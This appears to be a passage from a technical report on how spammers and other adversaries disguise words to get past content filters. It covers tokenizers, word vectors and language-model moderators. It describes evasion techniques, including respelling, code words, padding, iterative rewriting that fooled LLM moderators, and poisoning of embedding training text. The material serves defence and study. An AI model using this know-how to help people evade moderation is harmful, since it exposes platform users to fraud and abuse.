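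Continuous Word2Vec can give a disguised word a vector without having seen examples of it, but it relies on edit distance, which doesn't always reflect how similar two spellings look to a reader. Replacing the "a" in "cash" with "@" counts as one edit, as does replacing it with "x". If the cleaning rules fail to convert "¢@$#" and the tokenizer keeps it whole, it is four edits from every four-letter index word without those symbols, so it gets the same list as any other unfamiliar string of four symbols. Continuous Word2Vec cannot learn such a disguise from its context, however often people use it, but MOE and bridge-words can, as skip-gram does, because they keep fastText's training on running text.

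Adversaries can respond to any of these assumptions by changing how they disguise words. Ye and colleagues expect new forms to depend on events, memes and TikTok videos, and Sperduti and Moreo consider it nearly impossible to cover every misspelling with generated examples. The amount of work needed to update a method therefore matters. Chen and colleagues point out that methods such as MOE require training on a large text from scratch. Their own method, LOVE, avoids this, but somebody would still have to add new kinds of disguise to the typing errors used to train it.

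A builder can estimate the risk by leaving one type of disguise, such as symbols in place of letters, out of the pairs and training text, then testing the filter on that type alone. If the filter does well only on the types it was trained on, its average score will overstate how well it handles new types of disguise.

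## Word pieces and sentence context in language models

Platforms have gradually moved content moderation from filters built on BERT to large language models, as Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *EvoHarmBench*. Both kinds of model look up *word pieces*, which are fragments from a fixed list, instead of whole words. Every disguised spelling therefore gets vectors, but often only those of its fragments, and the model has to work out the word from these and the rest of the sentence. Language models have done this well for light misspellings in obvious spam, but much less well for words disguised by sound or replaced with code. Training on disguised examples helps a lot, at least with the kinds of disguise in the training text.

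### How "c@sh" comes apart

A word-piece tokenizer gets its list of pieces from a large body of text. In a common method called byte-pair encoding, the program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and adds the joined pair to the list. It repeats this until the list reaches a set size, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces.

Suppose the program has learned just three joins, in this order: c + a, s + h, and ca + sh. To split a new word, it breaks the word into characters and applies the joins in the same order.

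| Spelling | Pieces |
|---|---|
| cash | cash |
| cassh | ca, s, sh |
| c@sh | c, @, sh |
| cahs | ca, h, s |
| @a$h | @, a, $, h |

"Cash" is a single piece, and its vector reflects every "cash" in the training text. Misspelling it as "c@sh" splits it into three pieces, and "c" and "@" occur in so many other strings that their vectors carry almost no information about money.

A frequent misspelling can get its own piece. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", which a tokenizer trained on web text is more likely to keep whole than one trained on edited text. A popular disguise made only of letters could also get its own piece. But many tokenizers first cut the text at spaces and punctuation and never join across the cuts, so they would split "c@sh" however popular it became. The list of pieces is also normally fixed before the language model is trained,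 so a new disguise normally can't get its own piece until a new tokenizer is trained.

Language models get practice at linking different sets of pieces to the same word. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) list variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different pieces to encode them.

### One vector per word or one per occurrence

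Skip-gram and language models both learn from context, but skip-gram combines all of a word's contexts in the training text into one vector, which the classifier uses wherever the word appears. A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence of the word, using the sentence around it.

It does this with a step called *attention*. Each piece starts with a fixed vector from a table, and the model then mixes in information from the other pieces, giving more weight to the ones it calculates to be relevant. In a toy version with two numbers per vector, let "lime" start at (0, 1), "juice" at (0, 1), and both "share" and "like" at (1, 0). If the new vector for "lime" is 40% its own and 60% its neighbour's, ignoring "and", the results are

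"lime juice": 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0, 1)

"lime and share": 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.4)

The cosine similarity with "like" is 0 in the first phrase and 0.83 in the second. Skip-gram has one vector for both uses. Real models transform the vectors before mixing them and repeat the step through many layers.

A language model can also interpret a disguised word the first time anyone uses it, if the word's fragments and the sentence give enough clues. Skip-gram works better when each message contains few clues but there are many such messages. If "¢@$#" appears in 900 advertisements, its skip-gram vector reflects all of them. A language model that was not trained on "¢@$#" can use only the current message, which may be as short as "dm for ¢@$#".

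A model that uses sentence context can still be unreliable. BERT uses the whole sentence, but in Pruthi and colleagues' tests, a single well-chosen edit roughly halved its accuracy.

### How far one letter moves the vector

In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) measured how much changing a letter in a word affects the vectors that language models compute. They took 68,725 distinct words of more than three letters from Wikipedia text and replaced one random letter in each. They ran both forms through versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BLOOM and averaged the final vectors of each word's pieces. They compared the two forms first alone and then in the same real 100-word passage.

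Their example of "contenders" and "contelders" shows how much one letter can change a model's input.

| Model | Pieces of "contenders" | Pieces of "contelders" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | contenders | cont, e, ld, ers |
| BERT | contender, s | con, tel, ders |
| XLNet | contenders | con, tel, der, s |

Cosine similarity is a poor measure for these vectors. In some language models, all vectors point in roughly the same direction and a few very large numbers can dominate the result, so even a badly changed word may score close to 1. Matthews and colleagues therefore also used *Spearman correlation*, which ranks the numbers in each vector by size and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

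For words that were originally a single piece, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5 without context and averaged about 0.5 with the 100 words around them. Context helped BERT and XLNet noticeably but made almost no difference to RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger versions of GPT-2. The correlation approached 1 only for words that were in many pieces before the change.

This is a problem for filters because tokenizers keep common words whole, and many words that filters rely on, such as "free" and "cash", are common. More than a third of the English words in the test were kept as single pieces.

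Matthews and colleagues describe the result as a loss of 40% to 60% of a word's "semantic identity", which seems too strong. The vectors also contain information about spelling and grammar, so a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that half the meaning has gone. They also did not compare each word with an unrelated word in the same passage, which would have shown how low the correlation goes when the meaning differs. The changed vector might still contain enough of the original meaning for a classifier to use. The experiment does show that these models don't simply use the sentence to repair a misspelling.

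### Training on disguised text

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* tested whether training can make up for this. Its dataset, KOTOX, starts from 2,294 sentence pairs, each with a toxic sentence and a harmless counterpart. A program made three disguised versions of each pair, each combining two to four types of disguise. It applied the same types to both sentences in a pair, so a model could not succeed by treating odd spelling as a sign of toxicity.

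The table gives the F1 scores of three existing toxicity classifiers before and after further training. Guessing would score about 50.

| Further training | XLM-R, plain | XLM-R, disguised | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, disguised | HateBERT, plain | HateBERT, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| Plain text | 95.1 | 53.7 | 91.9 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 65.9 |
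| Disguised text | 96.3 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 71.3 |

XLM-R's results are the most informative of the three because it was already a multilingual classifier, while the other models were built for English. Training on plain Korean made it excellent at plain text but slightly worse at disguised text. When trained on disguised text instead, it scored 36 points higher on disguised sentences and no lower on plain ones.

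The same rules produced the disguises for training and testing, so the 89.6 probably overstates how well XLM-R would handle new disguises. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* also tests models on 144 disguised reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, but this test measures how well they restore the original text, not whether they detect toxicity. The chrF score measures the overlap in character n-grams between the restored text and the original. Training on KOTOX raised the score of Qwen2.5, an open language model, from 11.4 to 22.0 on the real reviews and from 15.3 to 36.3 on KOTOX's own disguises. The training therefore also helped with disguises that people had invented, but the gain was about half as large.

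Native speakers scored 82.1 when they restored 500 of the generated sentences, so the text was still readable. GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 on the same task after seeing five examples. A filter can recognise an insult without restoring the sentence perfectly, but the gap means an adversary has many ways to disguise text so that people can read it and these models can't.

### Large language models on disguised messages

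Large language models have done best on spam with light misspellings. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) altered 300 spam text messages by changing one character in each common spam keyword, inserting invisible characters or using look-alike letters. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the original messages and 98.7% to 99.7% of the altered ones, depending on the change. DeepSeek caught 89.3% of the originals but only 81.6% after the most damaging change. This agrees with earlier research summarised in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), where GPT-4 was the most robust of the language models tested on misspellings.

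The test was easier than real evasion in two ways. The visible changes left links and phone numbers, which are strong clues to spam, intact. All 300 messages were also spam, so a model that labels almost everything spam would look robust. The larger Llama 2 model caught at least 94.9% of every altered set, but in a separate test it wrongly flagged 52.6% of ordinary messages.

GPT-4's figures are also inconsistent. It caught 98.7% of the 300 spam messages but only 85.7% of the full set of 5,000 from which Salman and Basta say they picked them at random. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. Mixtral, an open model that they trained further on labelled messages, gave the stronger result. It caught at least 97.4% of every altered set and wrongly flagged only about 1% of ordinary messages in the main test.

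Code words are harder for language models to detect than respellings. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised up to about half the words in each, starting with the most important ones. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of respelling, but an average of 2.7 code words per statement was enough for half of them to go undetected. When a statement contained a single code word, the model could name the original word only 40% of the time, probably because a code word, unlike a respelling, keeps none of the original letters. Twenty statements is a small sample, and no people took part in the comprehension test, so some of the code words may have been just as obscure to readers.

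Disguises based on sound can get past a model that uses both word pieces and sentence context. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote in which people had replaced characters with similar-sounding ones. Half of the posts were offensive, and the rest were harmless wordplay or typing errors. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive posts, though it wrongly flagged only six harmless ones. The best model tested, o3-mini, missed 114. Both models are now old, so these results don't show how well today's best models would do.

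One of the posts translates literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind", but sounds like the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o called it an ordinary description. This is a harder version of the "lime" problem, because the other words in the sentence have changed too and support the harmless reading. GPT-4o missed 141 offensive posts. It missed 157 when asked to reason step by step, and 125 when given the pronunciation in Latin letters along with the post.

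All of these tests used disguises fixed in advance. Jian and colleagues found that leading 2026 models missed about 80% of posts that an attack program had rewritten over 12 rounds in response to a moderator's decisions.

### Giving the model the letters

A language model receives each word piece as a number from a list, and the number doesn't show how the piece is spelled. For example, the number for "cash" doesn't show that the word contains an "a". Two methods published in 2026 add spelling information to the vectors at the model's input.

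Rabe and colleagues keep the usual vector for each piece and average it with a second vector made from the piece's letters:

input vector = ½ × [piece vector + (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₆) / α]

Here b₁ to b₁₆ are learned vectors for the first 16 *bytes* of the piece, and α is a constant that keeps the two halves at a similar size. Computers store text in bytes, and a plain English letter takes up one. The program also rotates part of each byte's vector to mark the byte's position. The pieces "c" and "sh" would then share some letter information with "cash", which could help the model link them.

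In models with up to about 800 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), the change was worth about 8% of the training computation. Accuracy on questions such as how many times "a" occurs in "banana" rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Rabe and colleagues didn't test disguised text, so the benefit for a filter is still a guess.

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, replaces the learned table of piece vectors with a fixed code that records which byte is at which position, followed by one learned transformation. The similarity of two codes is

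cosine similarity = positions with the same byte / √(length of first × length of second)

This gives 7/8 = 0.88 for "separate" and "seperate", and 6/7 = 0.86 for "compute" and "commute", so the misspelling scores hardly higher than the unrelated word. If the program encodes "c@sh" as one unit, its similarity to "cash" is 0.75, the same as that of "dash". "@a$h" gets 0.5, which is more than the zero overlap it has in fastText. Later layers have to use the rest of the sentence to tell disguised words from ordinary words that look similar.

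Shravan tested the method on 110 pairs of prompts, where one version in each pair contained a typo. The model's most likely next word stayed the same in 61 pairs with the new code and in 52 with ordinary embeddings. The result comes from one small model of each kind, so the nine extra pairs are only weak evidence.

A *byte-level model* doesn't use word pieces. It splits both "cash" and "c@sh" into four units, three of which are the same. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this approach by training 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. They chose simple questions that most of the models could answer, then altered the spelling or formatting. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy in English, so a 10% loss would take a model from 80% correct to 72%.

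| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos, look-alikes and spacing | Styled Unicode characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 53% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 55% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 53% |

The byte-level model was the best at ordinary spelling errors but only about average on the other two kinds of change. A styled letter, such as one inside a circle, has different bytes from the plain letter, so the model cannot use their similar appearance. XGLM did far better on styled letters because its tokenizer first converts them to plain ones, so this simple cleaning rule helped more than a change of tokenizer.

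A byte-level model also needs nearly five times as many units to cover the same text as a model using the word pieces of Google's Gemma 2. In Altıntaş and colleagues' training text, 100 billion units covered about 100 gigabytes as bytes and 471 gigabytes as word pieces. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still struggle to match word-piece models in training efficiency and in performance on practical tasks. A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. With the same tokenizer, average losses were 26% for models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% for one with seven billion.

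### When fixed vectors are still worth using

The clearest reason to use fixed vectors is that they need much less computation. Averaging the 200-number vectors of a 15-word message takes about 3,000 additions. A language model with one billion parameters does roughly two billion calculations for every word piece, or 40 billion for a message of 20 pieces. A platform with millions of messages a day could run a fixed-vector classifier on all of them and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. The definition of "doubtful" has to be broad, because any message that the first classifier wrongly passes never reaches the language model.

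Rojas–Galeano (2021), in *Using BERT Encoding to Tackle the Mad-lib Attack in SMS Spam Detection*, found that a simple classifier based on word counts came close to BERT on unaltered spam, with a balanced accuracy of about 94% against 96%. He suggests running both and retraining the filter when their results begin to diverge, since this may mean that spammers have changed their wording.

Small language models trained on KOTOX came close to GPT-4.1, and sometimes beat it, at detecting disguised toxicity when GPT-4.1 was given only five examples. But the small models need labelled messages, while skip-gram can learn a new disguise from unlabelled text.

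That matters most in languages with few labelled datasets and no strong language model. Luxembourgish news comments were enough for Lutgen and colleagues to find hundreds of groups of spelling variants with fastText. *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* (2022) reports that a sentiment classifier scored an F1 of 66.7% with fastText vectors trained from scratch and 64.6% with ready-made ones trained on web pages and Wikipedia. The difference is small, but it suggests that a team without a huge text collection can do as well with its own vectors. The gap between results on plain and disguised Korean is a reason to test any multilingual model on local disguises before relying on it.

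Fixed vectors also make it easier to find new coded terms, because each term has only one vector to compare. With a language model, an analyst has to choose which layer to use and average the vectors from many occurrences of a term. Freeman and colleagues found new emojis with their own language model, but this approach takes more computation.

To combine the two approaches, reviewers could check the neighbours that skip-gram finds and add the confirmed code words, with their meanings, to the prompt of the language model that moderates the posts. Nobody in these studies tested this combination. The pronunciation experiment on RedNote posts gives some reason to expect a gain, since GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive posts when the prompt contained information that the model had failed to work out for itself.

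## When the surrounding words change too

Skip-gram relates "c@sh" to "cash" only through the words around them, so changing those words can undo the defence. People make some of these changes without trying to fool anybody, while others require a group to agree on a code or one person to post a lot of text. Retraining the vectors on recent messages partly restores the defence, but the adversary will have written some of those messages.

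### A new spelling every time

Skip-gram cannot learn from misspellings that an adversary never repeats. Wang and colleagues set a minimum count of five, so a spelling used only once gets no vector.

Chat filters encourage this behaviour because users see at once which spellings fail. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes how players on the gaming platform Roblox respond when its filter replaces their words with "#" signs. Some change the spelling from one message to the next, and others rewrite the sentence.

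A short word has a limited number of readable disguises, though. Suppose a spammer uses three forms of "c" (c, ¢ and an opening bracket), three of "a" (a, @ and 4), three of "s" (s, $ and 5) and two of "h" (h and #). That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 spellings of "cash", including the plain one. A campaign of 1,000 messages would use each spelling about 19 times, which is enough to learn a vector for it, though an unreliable one. Inserting dots and spaces would create many more spellings, but cleaning rules can remove those that follow a regular pattern.

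People who want strangers to find their posts can't keep changing the spelling, because a hashtag groups only posts that spell it the same way. Among the Instagram respellings that Stewart and colleagues studied, 253 were one edit away from a banned hashtag, and these averaged at least 3,900 posts each. The least used group, 221 respellings at two edits, still averaged more than 220 posts each. Some spellings must have been much rarer, but skip-gram would have had plenty of examples of the popular ones.

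### Disguised neighbours

People who misspell one word often misspell the words next to it. Doval and colleagues contrast "that's my best friend" with "dats my bst frnd". With a window of three words, "friend" has the neighbours "that's", "my" and "best", while "frnd" has "dats", "my" and "bst", so the two words share only the neighbour "my".

If every neighbour had the same PMI (the measure of association that skip-gram's vectors approximate), the two rows would have a cosine similarity of 1/3. The true figure would be lower, because "my" occurs next to almost everything and so has a low PMI with any particular word. If the PMI were 1 for "my" and 4 for each of the other neighbours, the similarity would be 1 / (1 + 16 + 16) = 0.03. The words that people don't bother to misspell tend to be short, common ones, which provide the least information about their neighbours.

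Real text is less extreme, since some people write "my best frnd", with only one word misspelled. The program can also learn to treat "bst" and "best" as nearly the same neighbour, but it needs enough examples of both. Bridge-words, the copies with one letter missing that Doval and colleagues added to training, help less here than one might expect. "Friend" and "frnd" have no such copy in common, so the method has to rely on the character n-grams that "frnd" shares with "frend".

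A spammer can get the same effect by running the whole message through a program that respells every word. A filter could detect such a message by counting the unknown words, but teenagers' messages to their friends would also score high.

### "Cash" among different words

An adversary can also choose different neighbours instead of misspelling the existing ones. In the invented training text used to explain skip-gram, "c@sh" is in 90 of the 100,000 word-context pairs, 30 each with "pay", "only" and "deposit". "Cash" has the same neighbours in the same proportions, so their rows have a similarity of 1.

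Now suppose that half of the 90 pairs move evenly to "bread", "oven" and "recipe", which are as common as the other three context words. "C@sh" then has 15 pairs with each of six words:

PMI(c@sh, pay) = ln [ 15 × 100,000 / (90 × 1,000) ] = ln 16.7 = 2.81

The other five values are the same. With the columns in the order pay, only, deposit, bread, oven, recipe, and with 0 for pairs that never occur, the rows are

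cash: (3.51, 3.51, 3.51, 0, 0, 0)

c@sh: (2.81, 2.81, 2.81, 2.81, 2.81, 2.81)

cosine similarity = (3 × 3.51 × 2.81) / (√3 × 3.51 × √6 × 2.81) = 3 / √18 = 0.71

The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of pairs. The last column gives the odds for the earlier spam message, again assuming that the filter keeps a share of the word's evidence equal to the similarity. Those odds were 4 to 1 for spam when "cash" was spelled correctly and 0.4 to 1 when the filter could not use the word at all.

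| Pairs moved, out of 90 | Similarity to "cash" | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 45 | 0.71 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 81 | 0.33 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.4 to 1 |

The spammer has to move about 80 of the 90 pairs before the message gets through. This is fairly encouraging for the defence, but it depends on the new context words being common. If "bread", "oven" and "recipe" each appeared in only 100 pairs instead of 1,000, moving half the pairs would lower the similarity to 0.48.

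The 90 pairs also come from everyone who writes "c@sh", so a spammer responsible for a tenth of them can change nine at most, which hardly affects the vector. If only one spammer uses the spelling, they can change all 90, but a message that asks for money still has to mention paying somehow, and "pay" and "deposit" are the obvious words for it.

Innocent users may change the contexts of more disguised words than the adversary does. Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed TikTok creators who disguised words, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian", because they expected the platform to penalise posts on harmless subjects. Zhao, in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied the captions of more than 200,000 film summaries from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels, whose makers altered words they thought a moderation system would flag. If a film channel and a person making threats both use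 the same disguise for "kill", its vector will reflect film plots as well as threats. A filter that then treats the disguise as a mild word will classify most uses correctly but miss the threats.

### Ordinary words with a hidden meaning

A group can stop respelling words and instead give an ordinary word a second meaning. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* gives two examples from TikTok, "corn" for "porn" and "accountant" for "sex worker". As with "lime", skip-gram gives "corn" one vector for both meanings.

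The table above also covers this case if the two meanings share no neighbours and those neighbours are equally frequent. When 9 of 90 pairs come from the coded use, the vector has a similarity of 0.94 to the grain and 0.33 to "porn". When 81 do, the figures are reversed. The mixture depends on the training text, so a word like "pot" might get a useful vector from a forum about drugs and a misleading one from a whole social network.

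A model that processes each sentence separately doesn't have to average the two meanings. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) describes a method that uses the sentence around a word to detect such code words and work out what they stand for. Its detection accuracy was 30% to 400% higher than that of the best earlier method, which used one vector per word. A 400% improvement is five times the accuracy, so the earlier method must have been right at most a fifth of the time in that test.

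Fixed vectors can still help an analyst find such words. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), a study of coded political phrases, mentions several earlier projects that trained word2vec separately on two collections of text and looked for the words whose vectors differed most. "Pot" should differ more than "spoon" between a cookery forum and a drugs forum. The analyst can't simply subtract one vector from the other, because each training run starts from random numbers and the same word's vector may point in a different direction each time. The analyst can instead rotate one set of vectors until common words line up across the two sets, or compare each word's nearest neighbours, which don't depend on how each set is oriented.

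### Padding the message

Adding harmless words can also defeat a classifier that averages a message's word vectors, because each one reduces the weight of the incriminating words. Suppose it gives "free" a score of 2, "cash" 4 and "now" 1, and flags any message whose average is above 1. "Free cash now" averages 7/3 = 2.3. With nine neutral words added, each scoring 0, the average falls to 7/12 = 0.58, and the message gets through.

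Better word vectors would not prevent this, because the vectors are already correct. Naive Bayes is less affected because it multiplies the odds by a factor for each word, and a neutral word's factor is one. To keep the average, a builder could score short stretches of the message separately and use the highest score, but long harmless messages would then have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

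Padding also affects detectors that don't average word vectors, though often less than respelling does. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing toxicity detectors on comments that a program had altered in nine ways. One method surrounded the comment with distracting words, and another replaced letters with look-alikes, as in "id10t". The detectors' average accuracy was about 75% on padded comments and 57% on those with look-alikes. Perspective was an exception, with about 64% on padded comments and 65% on those with look-alikes.

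### What happened to the banned hashtags

The best-documented case of a community adapting over several years is the response to Instagram's 2012 ban on hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which had no such ban at the time. At least one respelled hashtag appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts about eating disorders but in only 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets. After the ban, the share of posts with a respelling rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. The change on Twitter was 3.4 points, small enough to be due to chance.

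The two platforms have different users, but the timing suggests that the ban caused most of the respelling. The respellings in the tweets were also much simpler. Of 608 tweets with a respelled hashtag, only 23 contained one more than one edit away from the original.

Newcomers drove the trend towards stranger spellings. They later drifted back towards ordinary spelling, while the next newcomers took the trend further. Stewart and colleagues offer several explanations, including that some newcomers may have been banned members with new accounts, who disguised their words more heavily to avoid a second ban. If so, removing accounts makes new spellings appear faster.

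The measure of extremeness is flawed because it counts every added character as an edit. Some of the most common respellings at three and four edits only added digits or an underscore to a tag. A person would recognise these immediately, and most of the tag's character n-grams, which fastText uses, would be intact.

Georgia Tech reported more mentions of self-harm and isolation around the respelled tags, so their context differed somewhat from that of the originals, though nobody had planned this. The change may do little harm to a filter, since the new surrounding words are at least as worrying as the old ones. A respelled tag's vector moves away from the original's, but probably not towards that of a harmless word.

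Later communities used abbreviations instead of respellings. *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023) maps 521 popular hashtags from tweets about eating disorders and related health topics, linking any two that appeared together in at least 100 tweets. Two abbreviated tags, one for eating disorders and one for self-harm, accounted for most of the links between the groups of tags on those two subjects. A tag that helps members find one another has to appear alongside predictable words, and skip-gram works best on words used this way. Its vectors could place such an abbreviation near the right topic even though the spelling gives little indication of the meaning.

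*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that, after the period of respelling, some users began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues that would connect their posts with eating disorders. A method that reads only text cannot classify a picture posted without text.

One of the Georgia Tech researchers, Stevie Chancellor, suggested giving people less reason to disguise the tags. Instagram could leave the tags searchable, show links on the results page to organisations that offer help, and suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. This would suit a platform trying to reach vulnerable people, but not one trying to stop fraud.

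### Retraining on recent text

Vectors go out of date as people change their wording. Tong and colleagues noticed that escort advertisers did this continually and, to avoid retraining, planned to switch to models that process characters, which they hoped new disguises would not affect. Character n-grams and byte-level models have only partly fulfilled that hope.

Wang and colleagues proposed the opposite, retraining skip-gram periodically on new ads. Their map of emojis would then place a new code emoji near the older ones it had replaced. They did not test this over time.

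How well retraining works depends on how often the spammer changes disguises. Suppose a disguise appears in two messages a day, a usable vector needs 20 examples, and the platform retrains every 30 days. A disguise that first appears ten days before a retraining has enough examples to get its vector then. One that first appears nine days before has to wait for the next retraining, 39 days after its first use. A spammer who changes disguises every week is never caught this way, unless the old disguises come back.

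Old misspellings may well come back, which is a reason to keep older text in the training data. Vectors trained only on last month's messages have no entry for a misspelling that fell out of use months ago.

Retraining the vectors also means retraining the classifier, because a classifier trained on the old vectors can't use the new ones. The same labelled messages can be reused, which avoids the work of labelling more. The classifier learns again from the old examples of "cash", and the new vectors extend what it learned to the latest disguised spellings.

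### Learning new disguises without forgetting old ones

A language model can also be out of date, but training it on a new kind of disguise can make it worse at recognising earlier kinds. *ContiGuard* is a method for avoiding this. Kang and colleagues built it around BERT and trained it on nine kinds of disguise one after another, using 2,584 labelled comments for each. The nine include inserted symbols, repeated letters, look-alikes, slang abbreviations, the padding with distracting words, and authoritative-sounding text added to make the comment more convincing.

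The method has three parts. A large language model examines each comment and writes down its probable meaning and any signs of toxicity. If x is BERT's vector for the disguised comment and a is its vector for these hints, the detector uses

combined vector = (x + w · a) / (1 + w)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the program calculates from the difference between x and a. A weight of 0 ignores the hints, and a weight of 1 gives them as much influence as the comment. Since the hints are in ordinary English, "id10t" and "i#dio!t" can lead to similar ones, and the detector can use what it learned from one disguise on the other.

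Another part deals with irrelevant details, such as how many times somebody repeated a letter. The program estimates how each number in the combined vector affects the scores for "toxic" and "harmless". A number that pushes both scores in the same direction does little to separate the two, so training reduces its influence on the decision. The remaining part stores a few comments with each earlier kind of disguise, includes them in later training, and penalises the detector if its vectors for them change direction.

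The table gives the average accuracy over all nine kinds of disguise after the last round of training. Each of the final three rows shows the accuracy with one part of the method left out.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, one kind after another | 78.3% |
| BERT, all kinds together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the hints | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without the stored comments | 84.7% |
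| ContiGuard without the treatment of irrelevant details | 85.7% |

ContiGuard slightly outperformed BERT trained on everything at once, which is the usual upper limit for this kind of learning. But BERT did not have the large language model's hints. Without them, ContiGuard scored about four points below BERT, so learning the disguises one at a time still reduced performance, and the hints made up for it.

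On the same comments, the existing detectors' accuracy was 14% to 36% lower for disguised text than for ordinary text, in relative terms, while ContiGuard's was 3% lower. This comparison favours ContiGuard because it had trained on the disguises in the test. In a fairer test from the same experiments, a detector trained on one kind of disguise did no better than guessing on many of the other eight.

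ContiGuard also did well on the disguises written by real users in *NoisyHate*, beating the 67.2% scored by the best detector in that collection's original study. It did better on these than on the generated disguises, and Kang and colleagues think the real ones are milder. When they screened messages without the large language model, the detector still did very well on *NoisyHate*, processing about 220 comments a second.

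Getting labelled comments is probably the main obstacle for a platform. Somebody has to notice a new kind of disguise, collect examples and label them before training can begin. Kang and colleagues found that a fifth of the data, about 500 comments per kind of disguise, was enough for good results, and that training then took nine minutes.

### When the adversary writes the training text

Both kinds of retraining use recent messages, and an adversary can post messages to influence the result. Schuster and colleagues showed that this works on word vectors. They chose 100 random pairs of words and added a small amount of text to Wikipedia, intended to move one word of each pair towards the other. With skip-gram, retraining moved the typical target from roughly the 180,000th nearest neighbour of the other word to the 37th.

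Skip-gram resisted the added text better than GloVe. With the same amount of added text, the moved word became one of the ten nearest neighbours for 35 of the 100 pairs with skip-gram and for 72 with GloVe. Doubling the added text raised skip-gram's figure to 49.

An adversary could use this to separate "c@sh" from "cash", or to move a harmless word close to a forbidden one so that the filter blocks innocent people. Disguised spellings should be easier to move than ordinary words because they are rarer. An adversary who adds 90 pairs to the invented text has written half of the examples of "c@sh" but only a tenth of the examples of "cash".

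Schuster and colleagues tried the obvious countermeasure, which is to remove sentences that don't look like normal language. They used a language model to discard the less plausible half of the sentences in a collection of tweets. This stopped the crudest planted text in most cases, but more natural planted text got through and still moved the vectors. Removing 80% of that text would have meant discarding 70% of the genuine tweets. Watching for sudden changes in word frequency did not look promising either, because new words often become popular overnight and the planted text hardly changed the frequency of common words.

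These filters used only the text. A platform also knows which account posted each message, so it can limit how many examples of a word any one account contributes and remove near-copies before training. Lutgen and colleagues' rule that a spelling must come from at least three users is a mild version of this. An adversary with thousands of accounts could get round such limits, but accounts cost money and platforms already look for groups of fake ones.

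The builder can also check the similarity of a list of word pairs after each retraining. If the similarity between "c@sh" and "cash" was 0.7 last month and is 0.3 now, a person should read some recent messages containing "c@sh" before the new vectors go into use. The cause may be planted text or an ordinary change in how people use the word. This check covers only the listed pairs. It can also miss a vector that moves a little each month, so the builder should compare the new vectors with much older ones too.

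A platform that retrains its word vectors every day learns new disguises quickly but has little time to notice text planted by fake accounts. Separate training schedules for analysts and the automatic filter would help. Analysts could look for new code words in vectors trained on yesterday's messages, while the filter uses vectors trained on older text, after moderators have had time to remove the fake accounts.

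### What changed wording costs the adversary

Fillies and colleagues tested what happens when an adversary changes more of the message, using seven language models and 700 English examples at five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise lowered detection, but it also made the altered terms harder to understand, at least for the language models that stood in for readers. Both effects partly followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

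The share of the audience that a message reaches is the chance that it gets past the filter multiplied by the share of readers who understand it. The adversary therefore usually does best with a moderate amount of misspelling.

| Wording | Gets past the filter | Readers who understand | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Respelled | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Code words | 80% | 40% | 32% |
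| Everything in code | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Respelling is the adversary's best option here, with a reach of 36%. If a better filter lets only 15% of the respelled messages through, their reach falls to about 14%, and the adversary switches to code words, which have a reach of 32%. The filter therefore reduces the adversary's best reach by only four percentage points. The reduction would be much larger if fewer readers understood the code words.

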